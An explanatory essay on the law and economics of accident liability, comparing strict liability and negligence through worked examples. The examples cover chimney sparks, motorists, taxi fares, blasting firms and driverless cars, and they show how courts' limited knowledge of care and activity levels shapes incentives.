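# Strict liability and the precautions and activity levels that courts cannot observe

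## Strict liability, negligence and what a court must know

Accident law determines when the victim of an accident can recover the loss from the party who caused it. It is a branch of tort law, which deals with civil wrongs other than breach of contract, and it covers cases as different as a pedestrian hit by a car and a patient who reacts badly to a drug. Courts mainly use two rules. Under strict liability, the injurer (the party whose activity creates the risk) pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, the injurer pays only if it took less than due care, the standard of care that the court sets. Negligence is much more common. Shavell (2005) notes in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economic theory, that the law reserves strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives.

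Since about 1970, economists of law have compared strict liability and negligence by the incentives they create. Much of the comparison concerns what a court needs to know. Under negligence, the court has to decide what the injurer should have done, while under strict liability it can leave that decision to the injurer, who then pays for any resulting harm. This makes strict liability appealing where injurers understand their own risks far better than judges do, as companies that build advanced AI plausibly do.

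### A spark from the chimney

Harvard's *Economic Analysis of Alternative Standards of Liability in Accident Law*, an introductory essay, illustrates the rules with a small domestic accident. A homeowner has a fireplace, and the prevailing wind carries sparks from the chimney onto the roof next door. There is a one per cent chance that a spark will set that roof on fire, and a fire would do $10,000 of damage. The expected harm is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size, here $100.

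The homeowner is the injurer and the neighbour is the victim. Care, or precaution, means anything that lowers the risk each time the owner lights the fire, such as a spark catcher on the chimney. The activity level is how often the owner lights it. An owner who lights a fire every night with a good spark catcher takes a lot of care but has a high activity level, and may still put the neighbour's roof in more danger than an owner who lights a single careless fire.

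A chimney spark catcher that prevents $100 of expected harm is worth buying if it costs $80, but not if it costs $200. If the sparks fell on the owner's own roof, the owner would make the right choice without any law. But if they fall on a neighbour's roof and the owner owes the neighbour nothing, the owner saves $80 by not buying the catcher. Many economists see accident law primarily as a way to make the owner take the neighbour's $100 of expected harm into account.

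### The Hand formula

A court that applies negligence needs a way to determine due care. The best-known test comes from Hand (1947), the opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, about a barge that broke loose from a Manhattan pier in January 1944 and sank. A tug's crew had taken off one of the mooring lines, nobody was aboard the barge, and the evidence suggested that an attendant could have saved it. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was at fault for leaving it unattended. Under his test, the owner is at fault if the burden of adequate precautions (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) times the loss (L). Given the strong winds, busy harbour and valuable cargo, Hand found against the owner.

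A precaution seldom eliminates the risk, so *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* treats the P in the formula as the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability of injury. The precaution is then required if its burden is less than that reduction multiplied by the loss.

The court also has to weigh each additional precaution separately. Suppose spark catchers are far too expensive, but a coat of fireproof paint costs $30 and cuts the expected harm from $100 to $10. A second coat costs another $30 and removes the remaining $10. Due care is one coat, because the second costs $20 more than the harm it prevents. A court that compared only totals would wrongly require both coats, since $60 of paint prevents $100 of harm.

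To get this right, a court must learn:

- which precautions the injurer could have taken, including any that neither side has mentioned at the trial;
- what each of them would have cost, in money and trouble;
- how likely the accident was without the precaution, and how likely with it;
- how large a loss a sensible person would have expected beforehand;
- what the injurer actually did.

Hindsight makes the probabilities especially hard to judge. By the time of a trial, the roof has burned and the loss is a known $10,000, so a precaution costing $9,999 can look worthwhile. It would have made no sense before the fire, when the expected harm was $100.

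Scholars disagree about how often courts reason in this way. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* describes the formula as influential in both legal practice and teaching. Wright (2003), in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the 'Hand Formula'*, argues that legal academics invented the test and that courts mostly apply standards of justice, which take account of the parties' rights and their relationship. Wright finds only eleven opinions from Hand's five decades as a federal judge that mention the test, and none in which Hand used it to decide whether someone had been negligent. The dispute matters because the economists' favourable results about negligence depend on courts setting due care at the level the formula would give, whether or not they use the formula. A court that weighs rights and relationships has no particular reason to choose that level.

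### Leaving the sum to the injurer

Under strict liability, the court must determine only whether harm occurred, whether this injurer caused it, and how large it was. It does not need to consider whether the owner should have used the paint. The owner already has reason to do Hand's calculation, because the owner pays for both the paint and any fire damage.

The table shows what the owner can expect to pay under each rule, assuming that a court applying negligence has correctly set due care at one coat.

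| Coats of paint | Cost of paint | Expected harm that remains | Total for both households | Owner's cost, strict liability | Owner's cost, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| One | $30 | $10 | $40 | $40 | $30 |
| Two | $60 | $0 | $60 | $60 | $60 |

One coat is cheapest for the two households together, and also for the owner under either rule. Brown (1973), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability*, first proved the general result. Let x be spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm. The total cost to society is x + p(x)h. Let d be the level of care that minimizes this total. An injurer under strict liability pays x + p(x)h, and so chooses d. Under negligence with due care set at d, spending more than d is a waste, since d already frees the injurer from liability. Spending less leaves the injurer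 liable and facing x + p(x)h, which is at least d + p(d)h and therefore at least d. The injurer again chooses d.

If a court has all the information it needs, strict liability and negligence lead injurers to take the same care. Any argument that strict liability produces more care therefore has to rest on what courts get wrong or fail to see. There is some reason to think courts do get things wrong, because they often find people negligent, whereas in Brown's model every injurer takes due care and so no one is ever found negligent.

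Setting the standard of care too low has different effects from setting it too high. If the court requires no paint, the owner buys none, and the total cost rises from $40 to $100. If the court wrongly requires two coats, it is cheaper for the owner to paint once and pay for any fire ($40) than to comply ($60). *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell 1980) points out that injurers are in effect strictly liable when the standard is so high that they prefer to fall short of it. In other cases, a standard only a little too high can do more damage, because injurers may comply and spend too much on precautions. Even when the court sets the standard well, it cannot require a precaution that it cannot observe, and it rarely rules on how often the owner may light the fire.

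Under strict liability, a court needs more information when victims can also prevent accidents. The Harvard essay gives the example of a farmer who lets livestock wander near a railway line, knowing that the railway must pay for every animal its trains hit. The usual remedy is a defence of contributory negligence, under which the injurer does not pay if the victim was careless. But then the court has to decide what the farmer should have done about fences. Shavell observes in the 2005 survey that when both sides affect the risk, any standard rule that leads both to take proper care requires courts to be able to calculate the best level of care for at least one of them. So strict liability removes the need to examine conduct only where victims can do little to protect themselves. In other cases, the court must examine the victim's conduct instead of the injurer's.

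### What counts as a good outcome

To call one coat the right amount of paint, economists need a measure of everyone's combined welfare. Shavell (1980) measured it as the benefits people get from their activities minus the cost of preventing accidents and the losses from the accidents that still happen. Suppose the owner lights z fires and gets a benefit b(z) from them, and let x and p(x) now be the care and the risk for a single fire. Welfare is then b(z) − z(x + p(x)h).

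A dollar has the same weight in this sum whoever loses it. Under strict liability the owner bears the $10 of expected harm that remains after one coat of paint, and under negligence the neighbour does, but the sum is the same for a given number of fires. Many people would think it matters a good deal who bears the loss. On one old view the owner should pay, since the owner chose to light the fire and the neighbour did nothing. Fairness can also count against strict liability. Firms that pay more in damages charge higher prices, and the Harvard essay notes that a fixed rise in price takes a larger share of income from customers with low incomes.

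Shavell deliberately left fairness, risk-bearing and legal costs out of his 1980 model. The people in it are risk-neutral, so a one per cent chance of losing $10,000 is as bad for them as a certain loss of $100. Real homeowners buy fire insurance because they are risk-averse, and a full comparison of the rules would have to consider which party can insure more cheaply.

Legal costs can remove the incentive to take precautions. In another of the Harvard essay's examples, a factory pollutes a stream and costs each of 100 residents downstream $10. A filter would cost $750, less than the total harm of $1,000, so the factory ought to install one. If only sixty residents can afford to sue, the factory expects to pay $600 and doesn't install the filter. The essay uses this example to argue that negligence is the worse rule, since negligence trials cost more and so discourage more victims. But the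 factory would make the same choice under strict liability if as few residents sued. Strict liability cases are simpler to try, but there may be more of them, so it is an open question which rule is cheaper overall.

### From Holmes to Shavell

Open Casebook's *Liability for Unintentional Harms* dates modern accident law to the mid-nineteenth century, when industrialisation sharply increased accidental injuries and deaths. Soon afterwards, Holmes (1881), a defender of negligence, suggested in *Lecture III* of *The Common Law* that courts might do better to judge less. He held that whoever suffers an accidental loss should generally bear it. Unless a prudent person would have foreseen the danger, he saw no more reason to make someone compensate a neighbour than to make him insure the neighbour against lightning. He also expected judges to gradually replace the vague figure of the prudent man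 with definite rules about what to do in familiar situations, as the rule of the road had already done for drivers. Such a rule is a conduct standard, a statement of what the injurer should have done.

One exception Holmes allowed was *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an English case in which a reservoir burst through an old mine shaft and flooded a neighbour's coal mines. In 1868 the House of Lords held the reservoir's owner liable although he was not at fault. Holmes did not think it wrong to keep a reservoir, but he wrote that there is "a limit to the nicety of inquiry which is possible in a trial", and that the safest way to secure care might be to put the risk on whoever decides which precautions to take. He offered this tentatively, as a reason for strict liability in a few special cases, and did not develop it.

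Serious economic analysis began with Guido Calabresi's 1970 work, which drew attention to the party who could avoid an accident at the lower cost. Shavell later objected that this idea works neatly only if either party could prevent the accident alone. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) took up the case for strict liability directly. Richard Posner championed the Hand formula as an account of what negligence law achieves, and his textbook compared strict liability and negligence in a few pages that Shavell called the clearest discussion he knew. Brown's 1973 model put the analysis in mathematical form but treated the amount of activity as fixed.

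Shavell removed that restriction in January 1980, letting injurers choose how much to do as well as how carefully to do it. He remarked that others had doubtless made many of his points before, and claimed credit mainly for treating them together. The same journal published an article by Mario Rizzo that March. According to *The Economics of Strict Liability*, a summary of the article, Rizzo thought efficiency was an impossible goal for tort law and preferred strict liability for that reason. Shavell argued almost the opposite, that strict liability can lead injurers to efficient choices that a court could not have worked out for them.

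This work was written about courts and human injurers, but little of the algebra depends on either. The evaluator (whoever judges and applies the sanction) could be a regulator, an insurer or a person rating an AI system's behaviour during training. The sanction could be anything that grows with the harm, including a penalty on an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision). If a sanction depends only on harm, does anyone still have to say what an AI developer or an AI agent should have done?

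## The motorist: how liability rules affect how much people drive

In a road accident case, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, drunk or looking at a phone, but hardly ever whether the journey was worth making. Yet careful drivers also hit pedestrians, and the more they drive, the more pedestrians they hit. The homeowner with the fireplace bought one coat of paint under either rule because the only choice was how much paint to buy. But when injurers also choose how often to do the risky activity, strict liability and negligence lead to different results.

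Shavell proved this in 1980 for accidents between strangers, people with no prior dealings. In the simplest version, only the driver makes choices. Pedestrians, the potential victims, walk a fixed amount and take a fixed amount of care.

### What the driver weighs

Let x be the driver's care and y the number of trips. Let a(x, y) be what the driving is worth to the driver after the cost and trouble of taking care. More care reduces it. More trips increase it up to a point, after which the driver would rather stay at home. Let l(x) be the expected harm to pedestrians from one trip, which falls as care rises. Twice as many trips do twice as much harm, so the total expected harm is y·l(x), and welfare is

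W(x, y) = a(x, y) − y·l(x).

The formula for the homeowner's fires is a special case, in which a(x, y) is b(y) − yx and l(x) is p(x)h.

A strictly liable driver gets a benefit of a(x, y) from driving and expects to pay y·l(x) in damages. The driver's net benefit is therefore a(x, y) − y·l(x), which equals welfare, W, so the care and number of trips that are best for the driver also maximize welfare.

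Now suppose the court applies negligence and sets due care at d. A driver who meets the standard owes nothing after an accident and is left with a(d, y). The driver then has only the number of trips to choose, and keeps adding trips until another would be worth nothing. The driver should stop earlier, when another trip is worth only l(d), its expected harm. As long as careful driving does some harm, the driver takes too many trips. In Shavell's illustration, people go for drives on a whim even though each drive puts pedestrians at some risk.

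Courts could in principle avoid this by ruling on mileage as well as care. Shavell thinks they don't because they would have to decide how many miles a particular person should drive, which takes much more knowledge than deciding whether the person drove too fast. They might also struggle to find out how many miles the person drove. Even if a court knew that a motorist drove too much over the year, it could not tell whether the accident happened on one of the excess trips. Shavell found one doctrine that fits this explanation. Courts sometimes hold it against people that they moved next door to an existing nuisance, and in those cases the judge can easily see that the activity (moving in) was a bad idea.

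### Five trips

A driver is considering five trips this week, worth $200, $150, $110, $80 and $40. Proper care costs $50 a trip and leaves an expected harm to pedestrians of $70. Without care, the expected harm would be $150, so the $50 is well spent. The last two columns of the table are for a stricter standard of care, which costs $85 a trip and leaves an expected harm of $45.

| Trip | Worth to the driver | After $50 of care | After $50 of care and $70 of harm | After $85 of care | After $85 of care and $45 of harm |
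|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 | $150 | $80 | $115 | $70 |
| 2 | $150 | $100 | $30 | $65 | $20 |
| 3 | $110 | $60 | −$10 | $25 | −$20 |
| 4 | $80 | $30 | −$40 | −$5 | −$50 |
| 5 | $40 | −$10 | −$80 | −$45 | −$90 |

Under strict liability each trip costs the driver $120, made up of $50 for care and $70 in expected damages. Two trips are worth more than that to the driver, who therefore takes both. Their net benefits are $80 and $30, so welfare is $110, the highest possible with these numbers.

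Under negligence, with due care set at $50 per trip, the driver takes care and pays no damages. Four trips are each worth more than $50, so the driver makes all four. The third and fourth are each worth less than the combined cost of their care and harm, reducing welfare to $60. A court that examined any single trip would find no negligence, because the driver took due care on each one.

If the driver were never liable, the result would be far worse. The driver would take no care and make all five trips, which together are worth $580 and cause $750 of expected harm. The same ranking holds in general in Shavell's model when only the injurer's behaviour affects the risk of accidents, with strict liability best, negligence second and no liability last.

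### Why the best negligence standard asks for too much care

The stricter standard costs an extra $35 a trip and prevents only $25 of harm, so the Hand formula would not require it. It still raises welfare from $60 to $70, because the driver gives up the fourth trip when each trip costs $85. Excessive care loses $10 on each of the three remaining trips, or $30 in all, but avoiding the fourth trip saves $40.

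Shavell shows that, under fairly weak assumptions, a court that has to use negligence should set the standard above the efficient level of care. Extra care makes driving less attractive, so the higher standard reduces mileage, which the court cannot control directly.

Raising the standard of care to discourage driving is a poor substitute, and it requires courts to know what people's trips are worth to them, which they don't. The stricter standard helps here only because the fourth trip is worth between $50 and $85. If that trip were worth $90, the driver would make it under either standard, and raising due care would cut welfare from $70 to $30.

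There is also a limit to how strict the standard can be before drivers ignore it. Like the homeowner told to paint twice, a driver will ignore a standard if meeting it costs more than efficient care and damages together, which here come to $120 a trip. The driver is then in effect strictly liable and makes two trips.

### Taxi fares and the number of taxis

A firm's activity level is how much it produces, which depends largely on how much its customers buy. Suppose the five trips are taxi rides for one passenger, care is the taxi firm's only cost apart from any damages it owes, and competition keeps fares equal to costs. Under negligence, the fare is $50 and the passenger takes four rides. Under strict liability, the firm adds the expected damages to the fare, which rises to $120, and the passenger takes two rides.

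The firm breaks even in both cases. What matters is that under strict liability the fare includes the harm to pedestrians, so that the passenger, who probably never thinks about them, takes it into account anyway. (If the people hurt are the passengers themselves, the comparison also depends on how well they understand the risk.)

*Strict Liability Versus Negligence in a Market Setting* (Polinsky, 1980) gives a reason why negligence would still fall short even if courts could judge a firm's output along with its care. In Polinsky's model, the firms in an industry are identical, and the damage each one does depends only on its care. If the number of firms is fixed, negligence works as well as strict liability, because each firm takes the right care and its output adds nothing to the harm.

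In the long run, new firms enter whenever they can make a profit. A strictly liable firm breaks even when its revenue covers production, care and damages. Under negligence, with due care set at the efficient level, revenue has to cover only production and care, so more firms enter. Polinsky shows that the industry then has too many firms, each producing too little, and a price that is too low.

A court cannot correct this by examining the firm before it, because that firm took due care and isn't responsible for how many competitors it has. Shavell accepted this qualification to his analysis and noted that the standard would somehow have to cover the whole industry's output. Polinsky observes that the same problem arises with motorists. Each person considering a drive to a nearby city decides whether to make the trip, and under negligence too many people will make it even if they all drive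 well.

A deliberately strict standard of care looks better in Polinsky's calculation than in the example of the five trips. The most expensive standard that firms will still meet costs them as much as efficient care and damages together, which corresponds to $120 a trip in that example. At that level, the price, the output of each firm and the number of firms are the same as under strict liability. The firms waste money on excessive care, but if the damage is large enough, this can still be the best standard available under negligence.

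### When negligence leads to too little activity

The motorist has to take care anew on every trip, by driving more slowly or watching the road. Other precautions are taken once and remain effective however much the injurer engages in the activity. Gilo and Guttel (2009), in *Negligence and Insufficient Activity*, argue that in such cases a negligence rule can lead people to do too little of the activity.

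They give the example of a factory that can eliminate its pollution by building a taller smokestack for $120. At low output the factory earns $1,000 and, without the taller stack, does $110 of harm to its neighbours. At high output it earns $1,100 and, again without the taller stack, does $130 of harm.

Under a negligence rule, the factory doesn't have to build a taller smokestack at low output, because the smokestack costs more than the harm it prevents. The factory keeps the whole $1,000. At high output the smokestack is worth building, so the factory must either build it, which leaves $980, or pay $130 in damages. The factory therefore stays small, and the neighbours suffer $110 of uncompensated harm. Welfare is $890, when it could have been $980 with high output and a taller smokestack.

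Here negligence produces both too little activity and too little care, the reverse of what happens with the motorist. Strict liability avoids both problems in this example. The factory would expand and build the taller smokestack, because that would leave it with $980, compared with $890 at low output after paying for the harm.

In *Insufficient Analysis of Insufficient Activity*, a response to Gilo and Guttel's article, Abraham (2009) praises them for seeing a possibility that earlier writers had missed. He summarises their remedy as holding injurers liable for failing to take a precaution whenever the threat of liability would stop them from limiting their activity, even if the precaution was not worth its cost at their present level of activity. To apply this remedy, a court would have to determine whether the factory was limiting its output to avoid building a smokestack, and how much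 it should have produced. That seems at least as hard as deciding how many miles a motorist should drive.

A later model, in Shavell's *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), can produce the same effect. It considers a rule under which a carmaker is at fault if it sells a car that isn't safe enough for the miles its owner will travel. Safety equipment lasts for many miles, so it is worth buying more of it for someone who travels a lot. Another mile exposes other people to more risk, but it also raises the standard slightly, and a safer car protects them on all the owner's other miles. If the protection outweighs the added risk, owners travel too little. In the usual models, where the best level of care doesn't change with the amount of activity, the owner always travels too much.

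So the familiar claim that negligence causes too much activity is right for drivers whose care consists of attention and moderate speed. When care consists of fixed equipment, negligence can lead to either too much activity or too little. In both cases, an injurer who meets the standard ignores the remaining harm when deciding how much of the activity to do.

### Pedestrians who can also stay at home

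Pedestrians can look before they cross, and they can walk less, but the analysis so far has left out these choices. When Shavell includes both, strict liability no longer has a clear advantage.

Expected harm depends on how careful drivers and pedestrians are and on how much they use the road. If people walk twice as much, drivers meet twice as many of them, and the expected number of accidents doubles. Under negligence, drivers take due care and pedestrians bear the losses from the accidents that still happen. Pedestrians therefore have reason to be careful and to skip walks that aren't worth the risk, while drivers drive too much.

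Under strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence, the positions are reversed. Drivers pay for the remaining accidents and so drive the right amount, given how much people walk. Pedestrians cross carefully, since otherwise they would lose their claim. But a careful pedestrian knows that the driver will pay, and has no financial reason to walk less. (The model treats every injury as a sum of money that damages can replace. Most people would rather not be run over, even with full compensation, so it probably overstates how carefree pedestrians would be.)

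Shavell calls choosing between these rules a choice of "the lesser of two evils". Strict liability with the defence is better if reducing how much drivers drive matters more than reducing how much pedestrians walk, and negligence is better if the reverse is true. He thinks this helps to explain why the law applies strict liability to activities such as keeping wild animals. The keeper is doing something unusual and risky that the law can easily identify, while nobody wants the victims to cut back on their ordinary activities.

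Shavell proved that no rule can get both drivers to drive and pedestrians to walk the right amount if all it does is divide the loss between them. Under such a rule, a court examines how careful each side was, makes the driver pay some share of the loss, and leaves the rest with the pedestrian. Suppose both have taken the right care and the driver is considering one more trip. Drivers will weigh the added risk correctly only if they expect to pay for all of the harm. A driver who expects to pay 60 per cent of it will make some trips that are worth more than 60 per cent of the harm but less than all of it.

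A pedestrian deciding whether to take one more walk is in the same situation, and will weigh the risk correctly only when expecting to bear all of the harm. But the driver and the pedestrian cannot both bear the whole loss. If the driver pays all of it, the pedestrian bears none, and if they split it, neither bears enough, so at least one of them will drive or walk too much.

Allowing damages to be larger or smaller than the loss makes no difference. The pedestrian receives whatever the driver pays, but that payment must equal the loss for the driver to choose the right activity level and must be zero for the pedestrian to do so. The argument also doesn't require harm to rise in exact proportion to activity. In *Two Decision Variables*, a short note on the same problem, Benoît assumes only that more activity on either side means more expected harm, and shows that a person's activity rises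 steadily as their share of the loss falls.

### Taxing trips and sharing losses

The proof holds only if every dollar the driver pays goes to the pedestrian. Shavell pointed out in 1980 that adding a tax on driving to the negligence rule would solve the problem. In the example, the tax would be $70 a trip. The driver would take due care to avoid liability. Each trip would then cost the driver $120, so the driver would make two. Pedestrians would receive none of the tax and would still bear their own losses, so they would still have reason to limit their walking.

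But the tax authority has to know that a careful trip does $70 of expected harm, and it has to count the trips. Under strict liability nobody needs to estimate the $70 in advance, because the driver pays for the accidents that happen. The authority would also have to vary the rate by place, time and weather, or it would charge the same for a mile of motorway at noon as for a mile of icy street after dark. A strictly liable driver has reason to consider those differences without anyone setting a rate.

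Another proposal is to split the loss when both sides were careful. Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016), in *Sharing Residual Liability*, trace the idea to Hugo Grotius and Samuel Pufendorf, seventeenth-century writers on natural law who saw no good reason to make either a blameless victim or a blameless injurer bear the whole loss.

Carbonara and colleagues argue that sharing losses need not weaken the incentive to take care, provided courts split only the losses that occur when both sides took due care. Economists had long dismissed sharing because someone who bears half of a loss seemed to have only half the reason to prevent it. Suppose a careful driver pays half of the $70 in expected damages. Each trip then costs the driver $50 for care and $35 in expected damages, or $85 in all. A driver who takes no care doesn't get to share the loss and faces the full $150, so taking care is still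 much cheaper.

At $85 a trip, the driver makes three trips. If pedestrians don't change their behaviour, welfare is $100, compared with $60 under negligence and $110 under strict liability. But pedestrians keep some reason to limit their walking, which they would not have under strict liability with the defence. Whether that is worth the $10 loss in welfare depends on how much their walking adds to the risk and how easily they could walk less.

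Shavell's proof still applies, so sharing the loss can't lead both sides to the ideal amount of activity. It can only reduce the harm done when one side's activity would otherwise be far from ideal. Carbonara and colleagues find sharing most attractive when the two sides are in similar positions with respect to the risk, or when there are policy reasons for protecting each of them. It also works as a kind of mutual insurance for people who dislike risk. Parisi, Dari-Mattiacci and Lovat (2014) are more enthusiastic in *Loss-Sharing Between Non-Negligent Parties*, concluding that sharing may be desirable in a very wide range of situations. The case looks weaker for motorists and pedestrians, since a car adds much more danger to a street than a pedestrian does.

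### Paying the state for driverless car crashes

The remaining way to make both sides face the whole loss is for injurers to pay damages to the state. Shavell (2020), the published version of the 2019 paper, proposes this for a future in which nearly all cars drive themselves. The people inside will then be passengers, with no driving for courts to judge, but they will still choose how safe a car to buy and how far to travel in it.

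Suppose that two such cars collide and their owners, A and B, each suffer a loss of $25,000, so the accident costs society $50,000. Under ordinary strict liability, each owner is both an injurer and a victim, so they pay each other $25,000 and the payments cancel out. Each ends up $25,000 worse off, as if there were no liability.

If each owner pays the $25,000 to the state instead, nobody receives compensation, and the accident costs each owner $50,000. Both now have reason to count the full loss when they buy a car and when they decide whether to travel. Together they bear $100,000, twice the actual harm. Shavell argues that this does not make them too cautious, because they are strangers who decide separately and each can prevent the whole $50,000 loss by staying off the road. It would make them too cautious if A and B planned their travel together.

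Making manufacturers strictly liable to the people their cars hit wouldn't help, although many legal scholars recommend it. In Shavell's example, another 1,000 miles of travel adds 0.015 expected accidents, or $750 of expected harm. A's manufacturer expects to pay half of that to other travellers and charges A a $375 fee to cover it. The other manufacturer covers A's own losses, so A makes the extra journeys if they are worth more than $375, as A would with no liability. If A's manufacturer pays the state instead, A pays the $375 fee and also bears $375 of uncompensated losses, which together equal the full $750 of expected harm.

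Shavell also concludes that ordinary strict liability would not make cars any safer. Without liability, buyers would bear their own $25,000 losses and would pay for safety features that reduce them, so in his model manufacturers would have as much reason to make cars safe as they would with it. This depends on buyers knowing how safe each car is. Shavell thinks they will learn this from independent testing, but where they don't, liability would do more to improve safety.

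The fee also has to depend on distance. If the manufacturer added its expected damages to the price of the car, the higher price would give the owner no reason to drive less after buying it. The owner would make extra journeys worth $100 to them even if those journeys added $375 to the manufacturer's costs. Insurance for conventional motorists can create the same problem. If the premium is a fixed annual sum, strict liability may affect whether someone owns a car but will have little effect on how much they drive it.

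Wagner, in *Double Liability for Autonomous Vehicles?*, considers the proposal so outlandish that lawmakers are very unlikely to adopt it. He notes that Finsinger and Pauly suggested a similar "double liability rule" for accidents in general in 1990. He also asks whether the theory can be right, since it implies that liability systems have developed in the wrong direction for more than two thousand years by making injurers compensate victims. That is a reason to check the argument, but it doesn't show an error in it. Compensation and deterrence are different purposes, and a rule can serve one at the expense of the other. Shavell would leave compensation to insurance that people buy for their own losses, which he considers cheaper than going to court.

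Concealment is the more serious practical difficulty. If A and B hide their accident, they save $50,000 between them. Driverless cars will record their movements, so the state could find out about most collisions, which is Shavell's main reason for limiting the proposal to them. He is not sure the rule would be worth using elsewhere. A pedestrian who receives nothing from the driver has little reason to report the accident, and when one side suffers nearly all the harm, strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence already gives fairly good incentives.

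## The blasting firm: precautions that courts cannot see

A firm that blasts rock to clear a building site can put a barrier between the explosives and nearby houses. It can also hire a good crew and train them well, study the rock, use less explosive, move the charges, and warn the neighbours before each blast. If a rock goes through someone's roof, a court can easily find out whether there was a barrier, but it will have more trouble finding out how well the crew was trained.

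Under negligence, motorists drive too much because courts don't rule on mileage. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that courts also cannot observe much of an injurer's care. The article mainly criticizes the American rule that confines strict liability to uncommon activities, but it also develops this argument at length. A strictly liable firm pays for the harm whatever the court knows about its methods, so it has reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Under negligence, it has reason to take only the precautions that a court will examine.

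Shavell gives the example of a construction firm deciding whether to replace an old crane with a safer one. Under strict liability, the firm might replace it, since the firm would pay for any accident. Under negligence, the firm might keep the old crane, knowing that a victim would struggle to prove the firm clearly needed a new one.

This argument holds even if strict liability doesn't reduce the amount of construction or blasting. Some activities are so valuable that people would hardly do less of them if they had to pay for the harm they caused, but Shavell points out that they would still have reason to do them more safely.

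### How courts get care wrong

A court may misjudge what a precaution costs or achieves, mismeasure how much care the injurer took, or never consider the precaution at all.

As with the homeowner's paint, a standard that is too low leads to too little care, and one that is slightly too high can lead to too much. Suppose a barrier costs $1,000 per blasting job and cuts the expected harm from $20,000 to $15,000 (figures from a footnote in Shavell). A court that thinks the barrier costs $6,000 won't require it, because it prevents only $5,000 of harm. Now suppose a second barrier would also cost $1,000 but prevent only $500 of further harm. A court that thinks it prevents $1,500 will require it, and the firm will waste $500 on every job.

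A court may also set the right standard but misjudge what the injurer did, for instance by relying on a witness who overestimates a car's speed. *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1984) and *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) study injurers who don't know exactly where a court will set the standard. Their reasoning also applies to errors of measurement, because a driver's incentives depend on how likely the driver is to lose the case at each speed, whether the court overestimates the speed or sets the limit too low.

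Let r be the risk that an injurer runs, B(r) what the injurer gains by running it, L(r) the expected harm, and F(r) the probability that a court will find the injurer liable. Society does best at the level r* that maximizes B(r) − L(r), but the injurer maximizes B(r) − F(r)L(r). At r*, the slope of the injurer's net gain is

[1 − F(r*)]L′(r*) − F′(r*)L(r*).

If this expression is positive, the injurer gains by running more risk than is best for society, and if it is negative, by running less. The first term reflects an incentive to run more risk, because the injurer may escape paying for the extra harm. The second reflects an incentive to run less, because a more careful injurer is more likely to pay nothing.

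Schwartz (1998), in *Legal Error (Proofs)*, describes a driver who could prevent $6 of expected harm by slowing down, at a cost of $4. If the chance of liability is 50 per cent, slowing down reduces the driver's expected liability by only $3, so the driver doesn't slow down.

Slowing down may also reduce the chance of liability, however. Suppose it cuts the expected harm from $76 to $70 and the chance of liability from 50 to 45 per cent. Expected damages then fall from $38 to $31.50, and the driver slows down. Suppose slowing down again costs another $4 and prevents only $2 of harm, but cuts the chance of liability to 40 per cent. The driver still does it, because expected damages fall by another $4.30. Schwartz thinks that care is usually excessive unless decisions vary a great deal from one court to another.

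That conclusion assumes that a negligent driver pays for the whole accident, even if it might have happened at a lower speed. Schwartz contrasts this with Kahan's example of a fence that protects people from cricket balls, where the best height is ten feet but courts mistakenly require eleven. If the owner is liable only for injuries that an eleven-foot fence would have prevented, paying for them costs less than adding the extra foot, so the owner builds to ten feet. Calfee and Craswell likewise find that when damages cover only the extra harm caused by negligence, uncertainty can lead to too little care but not too much. Schwartz could not say how often courts use each measure of damages, and found no evidence of how often they make these errors or how injurers respond.

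When a court never considers a precaution, injurers take too little care. Shavell gives several reasons why a court might not consider one. The court may be unable to observe the precaution, such as how often a driver checks the mirrors. It may not know the precaution exists, as with a new test a blasting firm could have used to predict dangers. It may also know so little about the costs and benefits that any ruling would be guesswork, as with the route a driver should have taken. Sometimes only the injurer has the evidence. A hunter who saw hikers earlier in the day should hesitate before shooting at a distant deer, but a court will probably never learn about the hikers.

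### The barrier and the training

Suppose the blasting firm can also spend $2,000 a job on training its crew, and the training prevents $6,000 of expected harm with or without a barrier. The court requires the barrier but cannot judge the training.

| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Expected harm that remains | Total cost to society | Firm's cost, strict liability | Firm's cost, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
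| None | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Barrier only | $1,000 | $15,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 | $1,000 |
| Training only | $2,000 | $14,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Both | $3,000 | $9,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $3,000 |

Under negligence, the firm builds the barrier but doesn't train the crew. Training would cost it another $2,000 and save it nothing, since the barrier already frees it from liability. The total cost to society is $16,000. Under strict liability, the firm takes both precautions, and the total is $12,000. If the court could judge training as easily as it can see a barrier, it would require both, and the total under negligence would also be $12,000.

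This example assumes the firm is certain that the court will overlook the training. Shavell notes that a firm that thinks the court might examine a precaution has some reason to take it, though perhaps not enough. The chance of discovery needed to make the firm train its crew depends on the damages it would owe if the court found out it hadn't. If it would owe all $15,000 of the harm that remains with a barrier, it will train the crew as long as the chance is above two in fifteen, or about 13 per cent. If it would owe only the $6,000 that training would have prevented, the chance has to be above one in three. So where courts award full damages, even fairly weak scrutiny can be enough to make the firm train its crew. Strict liability adds most when courts would almost never discover whether a precaution was taken.

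The firm also has to know, or be able to find out, what training achieves. A firm that wrongly believes training is useless will skip it under either rule. Strict liability relies on the firm's knowledge instead of the court's, so it helps only if the firm knows more than the court.

Strict liability can benefit even the people who have to pay the damages. Shavell imagines farmers who burn off undergrowth and occasionally set fire to each other's land. Each could prevent $500 of damage a year by taking a precaution that costs $100, such as getting others to stand by during the burn. Under negligence none of them takes it, because a court would lack the evidence to require it. Under strict liability every farmer takes it, and each is $400 a year better off.

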